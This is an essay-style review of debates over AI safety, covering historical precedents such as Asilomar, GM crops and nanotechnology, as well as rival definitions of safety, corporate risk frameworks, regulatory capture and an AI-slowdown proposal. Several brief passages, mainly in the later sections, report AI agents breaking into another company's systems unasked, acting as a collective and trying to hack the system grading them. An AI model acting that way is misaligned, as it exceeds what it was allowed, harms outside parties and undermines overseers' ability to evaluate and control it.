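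It is fair to call the principles "weak". Blue and Hogan point out, for example, that the one on personal data covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them. "Speculative" is mostly wrong, because only five of the 23 principles concern long-term issues, and the largest group covers matters such as privacy, responsibility and sharing the benefits. Blue and Hogan nevertheless read the principles as a way to promote "longtermism", the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. Their account of the surrounding ideas is unreliable. They credit effective altruism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describe it as a belief in creating wealth. Other people founded it, as a movement about using money and time to do the most good.

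The AI moratorium was also proposed at the wrong stage. Biologists stopped work in 1974 and then met to write rules. The Future of Life Institute published its principles in 2017 but didn't call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models until March 2023, when several companies were competing to build them. The companies did not pause. The 1974 pause was much easier to get because the people who asked for it were largely the people who would have to observe it.

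Long-term risk may not always have been the industry's preferred subject. Stilgoe appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in November 2017, and the episode notes include the question of why technology companies ignore long-term risks in their research (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Six years later, he and other critics complained that the same risks received too much attention.

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the organisers did much of what the critics had asked. Another Brigitte Nerlich post, *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026), describes 300 participants from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and indigenous organisations. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10 per cent of those present. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, counts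 the lack of a joint statement as a failure.

Nerlich prefers open disagreement to a false consensus, but she also sees a drawback. The scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule. An entreaty is a request for somebody else to act, so it gives a regulator nothing to enforce. Berg predicted in 2008 that a meeting with such contentious views would end in acrimony and stagnation. This is a difficulty for step 7 of Stilgoe's argument, although the public did not decide anything in 2025 either.

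A better test came in 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a recombinant DNA laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The residents coped with a technical subject, and they neither opposed the research outright nor simply deferred to Harvard, though one panel in an unusually well-educated city doesn't prove much.

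### Genetically modified crops in Britain

Blue and Hogan describe a meeting in 2000, attended by many of the original Asilomar organisers, which concluded that the model no longer worked. One reason was the fight over genetically modified food, where assurances about safety had failed to settle commercial and ethical objections.

British regulators assessed each genetically modified crop for risks to health and the environment, but shoppers often had other concerns. In 1996 British supermarkets stocked a clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes, and it sold well. The same year, modified soya from the United States arrived already mixed with ordinary soya, so people could not easily avoid it. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran discussion groups in Britain and four other countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Participants asked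 questions that a toxicology test can't answer: why anyone needed these crops, who would profit, who had made the decision, and whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies.

The government eventually tried both approaches. It paid for large trials on working farms, which found in 2003 that fields of modified beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and seeds, and so less food for wildlife, than conventional fields. Fields of modified maize had more than conventional ones. In the same year the government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?*, in which more than 36,000 people returned questionnaires and just over half never wanted to see such crops grown in Britain. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they don't represent the country. The organisers also recruited groups of people who had not come forward. These people were less hostile at first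 but grew more wary as they learned more. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of modified maize with conditions, and its maker, Bayer, dropped it within weeks.

This precedent is the best support for the democratic part of Stilgoe's argument. Even when a system has passed its safety assessment, people can reasonably object that it isn't needed or that the wrong people control it. The welfare agency's fraud score would raise the same problem, because proving it accurate would not justify having software judge claimants at all. Many people also feared that these foods would harm their health, but in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that they were less safe to eat than others.

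As at Asilomar, the lesson about speculation is the opposite of the one Stilgoe draws for AI. Campaigners warned that the long-term effects were unknown, and officials dismissed the warning because nobody had evidence of harm.

The comparison with genetically modified food is weaker on consumer choice. Supermarkets could remove modified ingredients when customers objected, and British shoppers lost very little because most of the benefit had gone to farmers and seed companies. But millions of people started using chatbots because they found them useful, and others encounter AI through an employer or a government office and can't refuse it. A boycott would not work well for either group, so formal ways of being heard matter more for AI than they did for food.

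### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the closest match to Stilgoe's argument about speculation, and he knows the case well, having written up a series of public discussions on nanotechnology for the think tank Demos in 2007. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could copy themselves, and warned that runaway copies might consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". British newspapers took it up eagerly in 2003 after reports that Prince Charles was worried. Meanwhile, manufacturers were already putting ultra-fine particles into products such as sunscreen, and toxicologists knew little about their effects on the body.

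In June 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their report, published a year later, covered grey goo in a short annex and concentrated on manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes. It advised regulators to treat substances in these forms as new chemicals, and factories and laboratories to treat them as hazardous until more was known. Evidence supporting that caution came in 2008, when toxicologists injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation much like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not.

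Grey goo was fanciful, but the less dramatic danger from toxic particles was real, and Stilgoe suspects a similar pattern with AI. However, the case gives little support to the distraction hypothesis. Alarm about grey goo was part of the reason ministers wanted an inquiry, and the inquiry turned attention to toxic particles within about a year. Without the alarm in the press, the particles might have received attention later.

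The resemblance to AI also has limits. No laboratory was close to building a self-copying machine of the kind Drexler had described, and in 2004 he and a colleague wrote that nanoscale manufacturing would not need one. Manufacturers could therefore give up the dangerous version without losing anything. Leading AI companies, by contrast, say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence and have raised enormous sums to do it. Sunscreen also could not turn into grey goo, whereas a general-purpose model sold for writing emails may also be able to find weaknesses in software.

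## Who decides what counts as AI safety?

Stilgoe's complaint that developers set the agenda also applies to the word "safety". The Bletchley summit on frontier models had "AI safety" in its title, but a year earlier the word had a broader meaning in American policy. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which began by calling for "safe and effective systems". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains that this use of the word came from conventional safety science. It meant limiting the data that systems use, having independent institutions audit the companies, and dealing with harms such as discrimination.

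In July 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had run the White House science office for much of 2022, published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short article in *Science*. According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued for a sociotechnical approach to safety instead of a narrowly technical one. They also made the democratic demand that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values a safe system should follow.

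Two weeks after the summit, Lazar tried to bring the two sides together by helping to organise a meeting at Stanford University between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the aim was to make AI safety deliver on its promise to reduce both present and future harms.

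*AI safety on whose terms?* states a position and offers little evidence for it. Other researchers have since looked for evidence in the research community that grew up around existential risk and in the companies that build the models. The two overlap because many members of the community work for the companies. Even if a small group does define safety, its definition could still be a good one, so judging the definition requires separate evidence.

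### A community with its own forums and funders

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace the community's main ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examine four activities that keep it going: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

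Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the consequences of AI. The student joins a campus group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, discovers the AI safety community's forums, and chooses a career partly because of what people write there. Later the student builds language models at a company and spends free time reading forum papers about making them safer. Most of the student's advice along the way has come from people who think catastrophe is the main problem, though nobody has deceived the student. Ahmed and colleagues say that this path closely resembles real ones, and that members of the community now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

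Funding sped this up. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, funded many of the community's organisations and projects. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. She said the professors treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what the funder hoped to promote. She contrasted this with tobacco-funded research, where people expect disclosure. She and her colleagues had also seen users on the forums suggest not mentioning a project's connection to effective altruism.

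The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt in late 2022, and the community kept growing, so one rich donor can't be the whole explanation.

Much of this is how any new field gets started. Cancer charities also recruit students, pay for research and offer prizes, and this isn't evidence that the danger of cancer is exaggerated. The complaint about disclosure is fair. But to show that AI safety is unusually closed, Ahmed and colleagues would have to compare it with another field, and they chose not to study AI ethics and other parallel communities in depth. AI ethics has its own networks. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. The editors' reason was that reviewers elsewhere had objected to papers that discussed power. AI safety researchers could give a similar reason for setting up their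 own forums.

Publications that follow the field closely have also raised concerns about its insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers concerned about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

The members don't all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might turn out and what could go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer that a misaligned system might take over, but more of them rejected standard views than the interviewer had expected. The sample is small, however, and Ahmed and colleagues' description requires only that members agree that catastrophe is the thing to study. It could still hold if they disagree about how a catastrophe would happen.

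### What three companies write about safety

For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven keywords, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents were 38 updates on policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces, and nine help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a set of labels by reading samples, and one of them then applied the labels to all the documents. The study used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language makes some people seem entitled to decide.

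Their clearest finding is that the companies wrote that everybody shares responsibility, including users, governments and civil society. The companies were much vaguer about accountability, which means having to explain and answer for a harm that has already happened. Users have a policy to obey and a way to report problems, but they can't learn from these documents who will face the consequences if a model hurts someone.

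The companies also said how they wanted to be regulated. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies cited their own committees, experts and stages of testing as evidence that they could be trusted. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the technology's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough, which implies that building the technology qualifies a company to oversee it.

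The lists of risks, however, were long, and included bias, toxic language and misinformation as well as bioweapons and models that deceive their makers. So the study supports the claim that companies present themselves as the natural authorities on safety, but offers little evidence that they equate safety with preventing catastrophe.

De and colleagues acknowledge that they read only public documents and covered only three companies, and that their interpretations can't be generalised. They also didn't test whether the documents influence anyone. Some of the most quotable passages were written well before ChatGPT. OpenAI's charter dates from 2018 and Google's remarks on liability from 2019.

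A more serious problem is that the companies could hardly have written anything that would count in their favour. Google, for example, wrote that it would be undemocratic to let companies alone set standards for the most far-reaching uses of AI. De and colleagues read this as reinforcing Google's authority over all the other uses. If resisting oversight and asking for it both count as claiming authority, a company's documents can't show whether it would let anyone overrule it, and we would have to look at what it does instead.

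### A reliable model in an unsafe system

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, objects to what developers and many researchers mean by safety. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around dangerous technologies such as aircraft, and especially on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) begins with Leveson's principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified. Safety means that people don't get hurt, which also depends on the operators, the other machines, the rules and the surroundings. Engineers can therefore test a model's reliability in a laboratory, but they can judge safety only for a whole system in a particular use. When a developer announces that a model has passed its safety tests,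 the result is mostly evidence of reliability.

Suppose two million families claim benefits from the welfare agency and 1 per cent of them, or 20,000, are cheating. The agency buys a fraud-scoring model that correctly classifies 99 per cent of cheats and 99 per cent of honest families. The model flags 19,800 cheats, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 1,980,000 honest families, which is another 19,800. Half of the families it flags are innocent, even though the model works as promised.

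The harm depends on what the agency does after a family is flagged. It might stop payments immediately and take months to hear an appeal, or it might keep paying while a caseworker checks the file.

| Accuracy of the model | What follows a flag | Honest families flagged | Honest families who lose income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Payments stop | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| 99.5 per cent | Payments stop | 9,900 | 9,900 |
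| 98 per cent | A caseworker checks while payments continue | 39,600 | None, if the checks work |

The 98 per cent model wrongly flags four times as many honest families as the 99.5 per cent model, but the agency that uses it does less damage. This protection costs money because caseworkers must check all 59,200 families the model flags. If each check takes half an hour, that is a year's work for about 18 caseworkers.

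Dobbe says the agency should start from the harm it wants to prevent, such as an honest family losing its income because of a flag. The agency then needs a goal that includes this constraint, the power to act on it, a way to find out when a flag was wrong, and an understanding of what a stopped payment does to a family. In Dobbe's account, most of these were missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. But the Dutch algorithms also discriminated by ethnicity and income, so the case doesn't show which effects came from a bad model and which came from a bad system around it.

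Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) discuss a clearer case in *Unsafe at any AUC*. An American healthcare model picked out patients who needed extra care by using the cost of their treatment as a measure of how sick they were. Less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. A model with this flaw can send care to the wrong people even if it predicts costs very accurately. The developers missed the problem even though they had been worried about bias.

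Good results in one setting may also mean little in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

People can also use an unreliable component safely. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews get updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

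Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that safety goals make sense only for a particular use. This goes too far. If a model can't explain how to make a nerve agent, every system that contains it is a little less dangerous. And when people use one model in thousands of settings, its developer may be the only one who can make a change that reaches all of them. Dobbe advises using something simpler than a general-purpose model in many settings where mistakes can kill, and this practical advice is easier to accept.

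System safety also gives no reason to ignore catastrophes, since engineers are supposed to think about accidents that haven't happened yet. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risks from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions distract from real systems. But they also list limited imagination about what could go wrong among the reasons organisations underestimate risk, and they want AI developers to learn from disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

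### Who sets the pass mark?

Before releasing a leading model, a developer usually decides which dangers to test for, how much ability is too much, which tests would reveal it, and what the results mean. For example, an Anthropic document in De and colleagues' collection names two abilities to look for: helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and designing new and more harmful ones.

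Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, where the lower threshold concerns known kinds of weapon and the higher one novel kinds. In the September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

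Anthropic had both set the threshold and made the judgement. The judgement may well have been right. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had also placed one of its own models over the lower threshold, which it would be unlikely to do if the tests existed only to clear its products.

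The arrangement would be under most strain when a test result was close to the threshold, because a company with a product to release would have to decide whether the test was too hard or whether the threshold had been set correctly. Government testers and outside auditors can catch mistakes in the testing, but they don't give the public a say in what the company tests for.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a somewhat different approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Earlier that autumn it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has now introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

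This partly answers Dobbe's objection, because a safety case can cover the whole system, not only the model. A model may be safe enough for a few researchers on a closed network but unsafe for the public, and reviewing each move separately takes this into account.

Someone outside the company usually reviews a safety case. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Britain later required operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation to a regulator, which could reject it. Operators had to make the case because they knew their platforms best. A company that adopts safety cases voluntarily benefits from writing down its reasoning, but voluntary adoption alone gives no one outside the company the power to reject them, and the company can change its own rules later.

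### What developers know that others don't

Developers can reply that they should lead on safety because they know the most. Dobbe also points out this gap in knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts, identified it as a problem for governments and independent researchers. Developers gain some of this knowledge by running their services. Anthropic, for instance, analyses how people use its models with a system called Clio, which it says can uncover coordinated misuse that nobody would notice in a single conversation.

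This is a good reason to involve developers, and outsiders would probably write worse tests without them. But the gap exists partly because companies keep information to themselves, and they could narrow it by publishing more. Having the only evidence doesn't give a company the right to decide how much risk other people should accept.

Developers also lack knowledge that others have. OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much in a lab and can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. The Cumbrian farmers knew how their sheep would behave inside a fence, and a caseworker similarly knows whether families understand the letters the welfare agency sends them. Testing the model on its own would not reveal whether they do.

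### Is the field broader than its image?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, dispute the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched two large databases of academic papers for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. Their search closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened.

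The review sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where a system makes mistakes because its data are messy or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the classic worries about an AI system that resists correction or rewrites its own code. In a map of the words in titles and abstracts, the biggest cluster concerned people and society, including trust and accountability. The other clusters covered the control of learning agents, accurate classification, and defence against attacks on models.

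Some of this breadth comes from the search terms. "Robust" is a long-established term in statistics, and a researcher who trains a classifier on badly labelled photographs may not feel part of the AI safety field. To limit this problem, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as a motivation. But they excluded most preprints and all forum discussions, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, and they warn that this leaves out a significant part of the field.

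The review is good evidence that many scientists work on AI safety without any interest in human extinction. It doesn't show which of these scientists governments listen to, which was Lazar and Nelson's concern. Much of the work it covers is also about making models more reliable, so Dobbe could accept all of the findings and still think the field was studying the wrong thing.

### Should safety cover every harm?

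Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They defend this definition against two narrower ones, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

They object to the catastrophic definition because many large and small harms have the same causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such things. Researchers also test most of their techniques on current models, and the techniques rarely depend on how large the harm would be. A definition limited to catastrophe would split this work arbitrarily and keep useful experts out of policy discussions.

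The engineering definition is flawed in a different way because it leaves out philosophical work on whether very capable systems would tend to seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also see no precedent in traditional safety engineering for harms from autonomous AI agents. This challenges the view that system safety already has all the tools AI needs.

They want companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places. They reply to the worry that work on catastrophes would then suffer by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

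The proposal is a sensible way to use the word "safety", and would make it harder for a company to call a product safe after testing it only for weapons risks. The argument that it would reduce more harm is less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a community that always chooses the most effective projects with communities that restrict their choice, so the unrestricted community reduces more harm almost by definition. Real institutions can't so easily compare a small chance of a pandemic with 20,000 wrongly stopped benefit payments.

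The broad definition also leaves out the question that Lazar and Nelson asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider power and legitimacy important but mostly outside AI safety, because they are not about reducing harm. But someone would still have to rank the harms, and who does the ranking matters more as the definition covers more of them.

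## Does talk of catastrophe serve the companies that build AI?

Critics describe three ways warnings of disaster could benefit AI companies. The warnings could advertise how powerful a product is, lead governments to write rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or turn attention from what a product does now to what a later one might do. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists all three, and adds that media companies benefit too.

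The claim that "it's all marketing" often combines three explanations that predict different conduct. If the warnings are advertising, companies should warn loudest when they are raising money, and investors should respond. If companies want rules that protect them, they should support those rules when a legislature is about to vote. If they want to shift blame, they should accept rules about future disasters and fight rules about products they already sell. A company can also profit from a warning it sincerely believes, so profit alone doesn't show that it gave the warning for that purpose.

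### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about the technology it targets. Vinsel was complaining about critics rather than companies, and one of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary that accepted social media firms' claims to advertisers about their power over people's behaviour. Such criticism advertises a firm's technology without anyone at the firm having to plan it.

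Vinsel makes the same complaint about his own field. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he criticises scholars who denounce the harms of technology but study whatever "emerging" invention is in fashion instead of technologies already hurting people.

Others make the stronger charge that companies spread fear on purpose. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. Emily Bender finds the rhetoric of "doomers" and "boosters" nearly indistinguishable.

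The timing fits this charge. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for caution in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). But Anthropic was also telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, which advertises the technology's power without mentioning extinction. The charge also relies on the assumption that investors pay more for a company whose chief executive says the technology could end badly, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether such talk drives investment at all.

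Some of the warnings also predate the products. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar point about Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of using fear to sell. The gift is weak evidence of sincerity, since a billionaire can easily afford to spend that much on his reputation. Still, these fears weren't invented to promote chatbots, because the companies' chatbots didn't exist yet.

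Criti-hype also requires exaggeration. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. Describing an ability that a model has already used is just reporting, though forecasts of much worse to come could still be hype.

### Rules as a barrier

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year in sales, but half of revenue for one that makes $20 million. The large company might welcome the law, even though it has to pay for the audit, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford it.

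The strongest evidence for this theory is Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, when he said that a new agency should license the most capable models. A better test came the following year with SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If the largest firms wanted safety rules as a barrier to competitors, they had reason to support the bill.

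| Company | On SB 1047 in 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the federal government in 2025 for relief from state AI laws |
| Google | Opposed it | Asked the federal government in 2025 to override state rules on frontier AI |
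| Meta | Opposed it | Set up political committees in 2025 to help candidates friendly to the industry |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Signed only the safety chapter of the European code of practice in 2025 |

Three of the biggest AI developers and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the existential risks behind the bill an illusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models and so could give people a false sense of security about smaller ones used for important decisions. A critic of the frontier framing could have made the same argument. The companies that opposed the bill benefited from the views that catastrophe is speculative and that frontier rules are too narrow.

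Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

This record doesn't fit a plan to keep small firms out. SB 1047 exempted models that were cheap to train, and the heaviest duties in California's 2025 law apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The record better fits a pattern in which most companies favor regulation in general but resist it when it might bind them. The American government doesn't look captured by Anthropic either, since it forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks in June 2026.

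Anthropic is the harder case, because it has asked for binding rules and would do well under them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that outside testers examine every model above a computing threshold and that the government be able to block a release. He says the company earlier backed only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. That is a fair reason to change position. But in 2024 Anthropic asked California to weaken the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It now wants the government to have such a power, at a time when it already does much of the testing that the rule would require of its rivals.

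### Blame moved to the future

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) put the third charge carefully. They work at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that both extreme hopes and extreme fears leave out the question of who is responsible. If the danger is a future superintelligence, the people who sold the welfare agency its fraud score are left out of the discussion. *Views on AI aren't binary* gives copyright and surveillance as examples of questions that companies would like to avoid.

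The best evidence that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies is xAI's response to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code had three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. xAI signed the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risks, and refused the other two, calling the copyright terms overreach.

Amodei's proposal has a similar limit. The government could block a model only because of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up those dangers. It could not use this power against a companion chatbot that harms children. Amodei wants the limit partly to prevent political favouritism, which is a reasonable worry. Much of the essay is also about job losses, surveillance and taxes. But the limit would leave much ordinary harm to other laws.

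If AI companies hoped that talk of future catastrophe would keep them out of legal trouble now, it hasn't worked very well. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, and by October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also have more direct ways to defeat rules about present harms than talking about superintelligence. In 2025, industry groups lobbied openly against a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

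### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, made all three charges harder to defend. Amodei (2026) argued in it that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

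His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Rivals responded within hours. Altman promised to let the evaluators in, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to Trent. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that Altman had just told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down. These promises required little of the companies, which agreed at once to let evaluators in but left the slowdown to later negotiations. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because a company that slows down alone mostly loses business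 to its competitors.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the best version of the capture argument because he doesn't accuse Amodei of lying. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes but isn't worried enough to delay selling shares. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills who works alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. Amodei pointed out that banks have government supervisors working inside them, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

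He goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his essay, Amodei asks governments to require evaluators at other companies, and his earlier proposal would let a government stop a release. The second step does deserve suspicion, since it may need waivers from antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Limiting the pace of development might also protect whoever is ahead when the limit starts, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

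By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. A case in which Anthropic held back a profitable model while its rivals carried on would settle the matter. Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or part of its lead many times, and outside evaluators could help check such claims in future.

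### The warnings as evidence in court

Four non-profit groups soon used the executives' words in a lawsuit against AI companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They are suing under California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

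Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) repeats AI companies' warnings about catastrophe and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably lead to the end of the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They also cite Anthropic's share registration documents, in which the company told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

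A critic of hype distrusts the warnings because they serve the companies' interests, while these plaintiffs treat the same sentences as admissions. The share documents show how hard it is to choose between these readings, because a company that tells investors about a danger is also protecting itself from investors who might sue later. Whatever the court decides, the suit shows that a warning can hurt the company that issues it, which people who explain the warnings as advertising tend to overlook.

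The suit also makes it difficult to describe concern about catastrophe as an industry project, because the plaintiffs, whom Swenson describes as online safety and consumer groups, want the companies to stop. They do say that the threat has forced them to divert resources from other planned work. That sounds like the distraction hypothesis, though the plaintiffs also have a legal reason to say it, since they have to show a loss.

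### Who has nothing to gain?

Many people who warn of catastrophe don't sell AI. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, which Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed. The off switch that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants would ruin the companies' plans. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares were due to vest, because he feared that the technology could kill everyone. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objects that Coxon held these views before he joined the industry and that an organised network helped to publicise his exit. But Goertzel considers the fear heartfelt, and a publicity campaign doesn't explain why Coxon would give up the shares.

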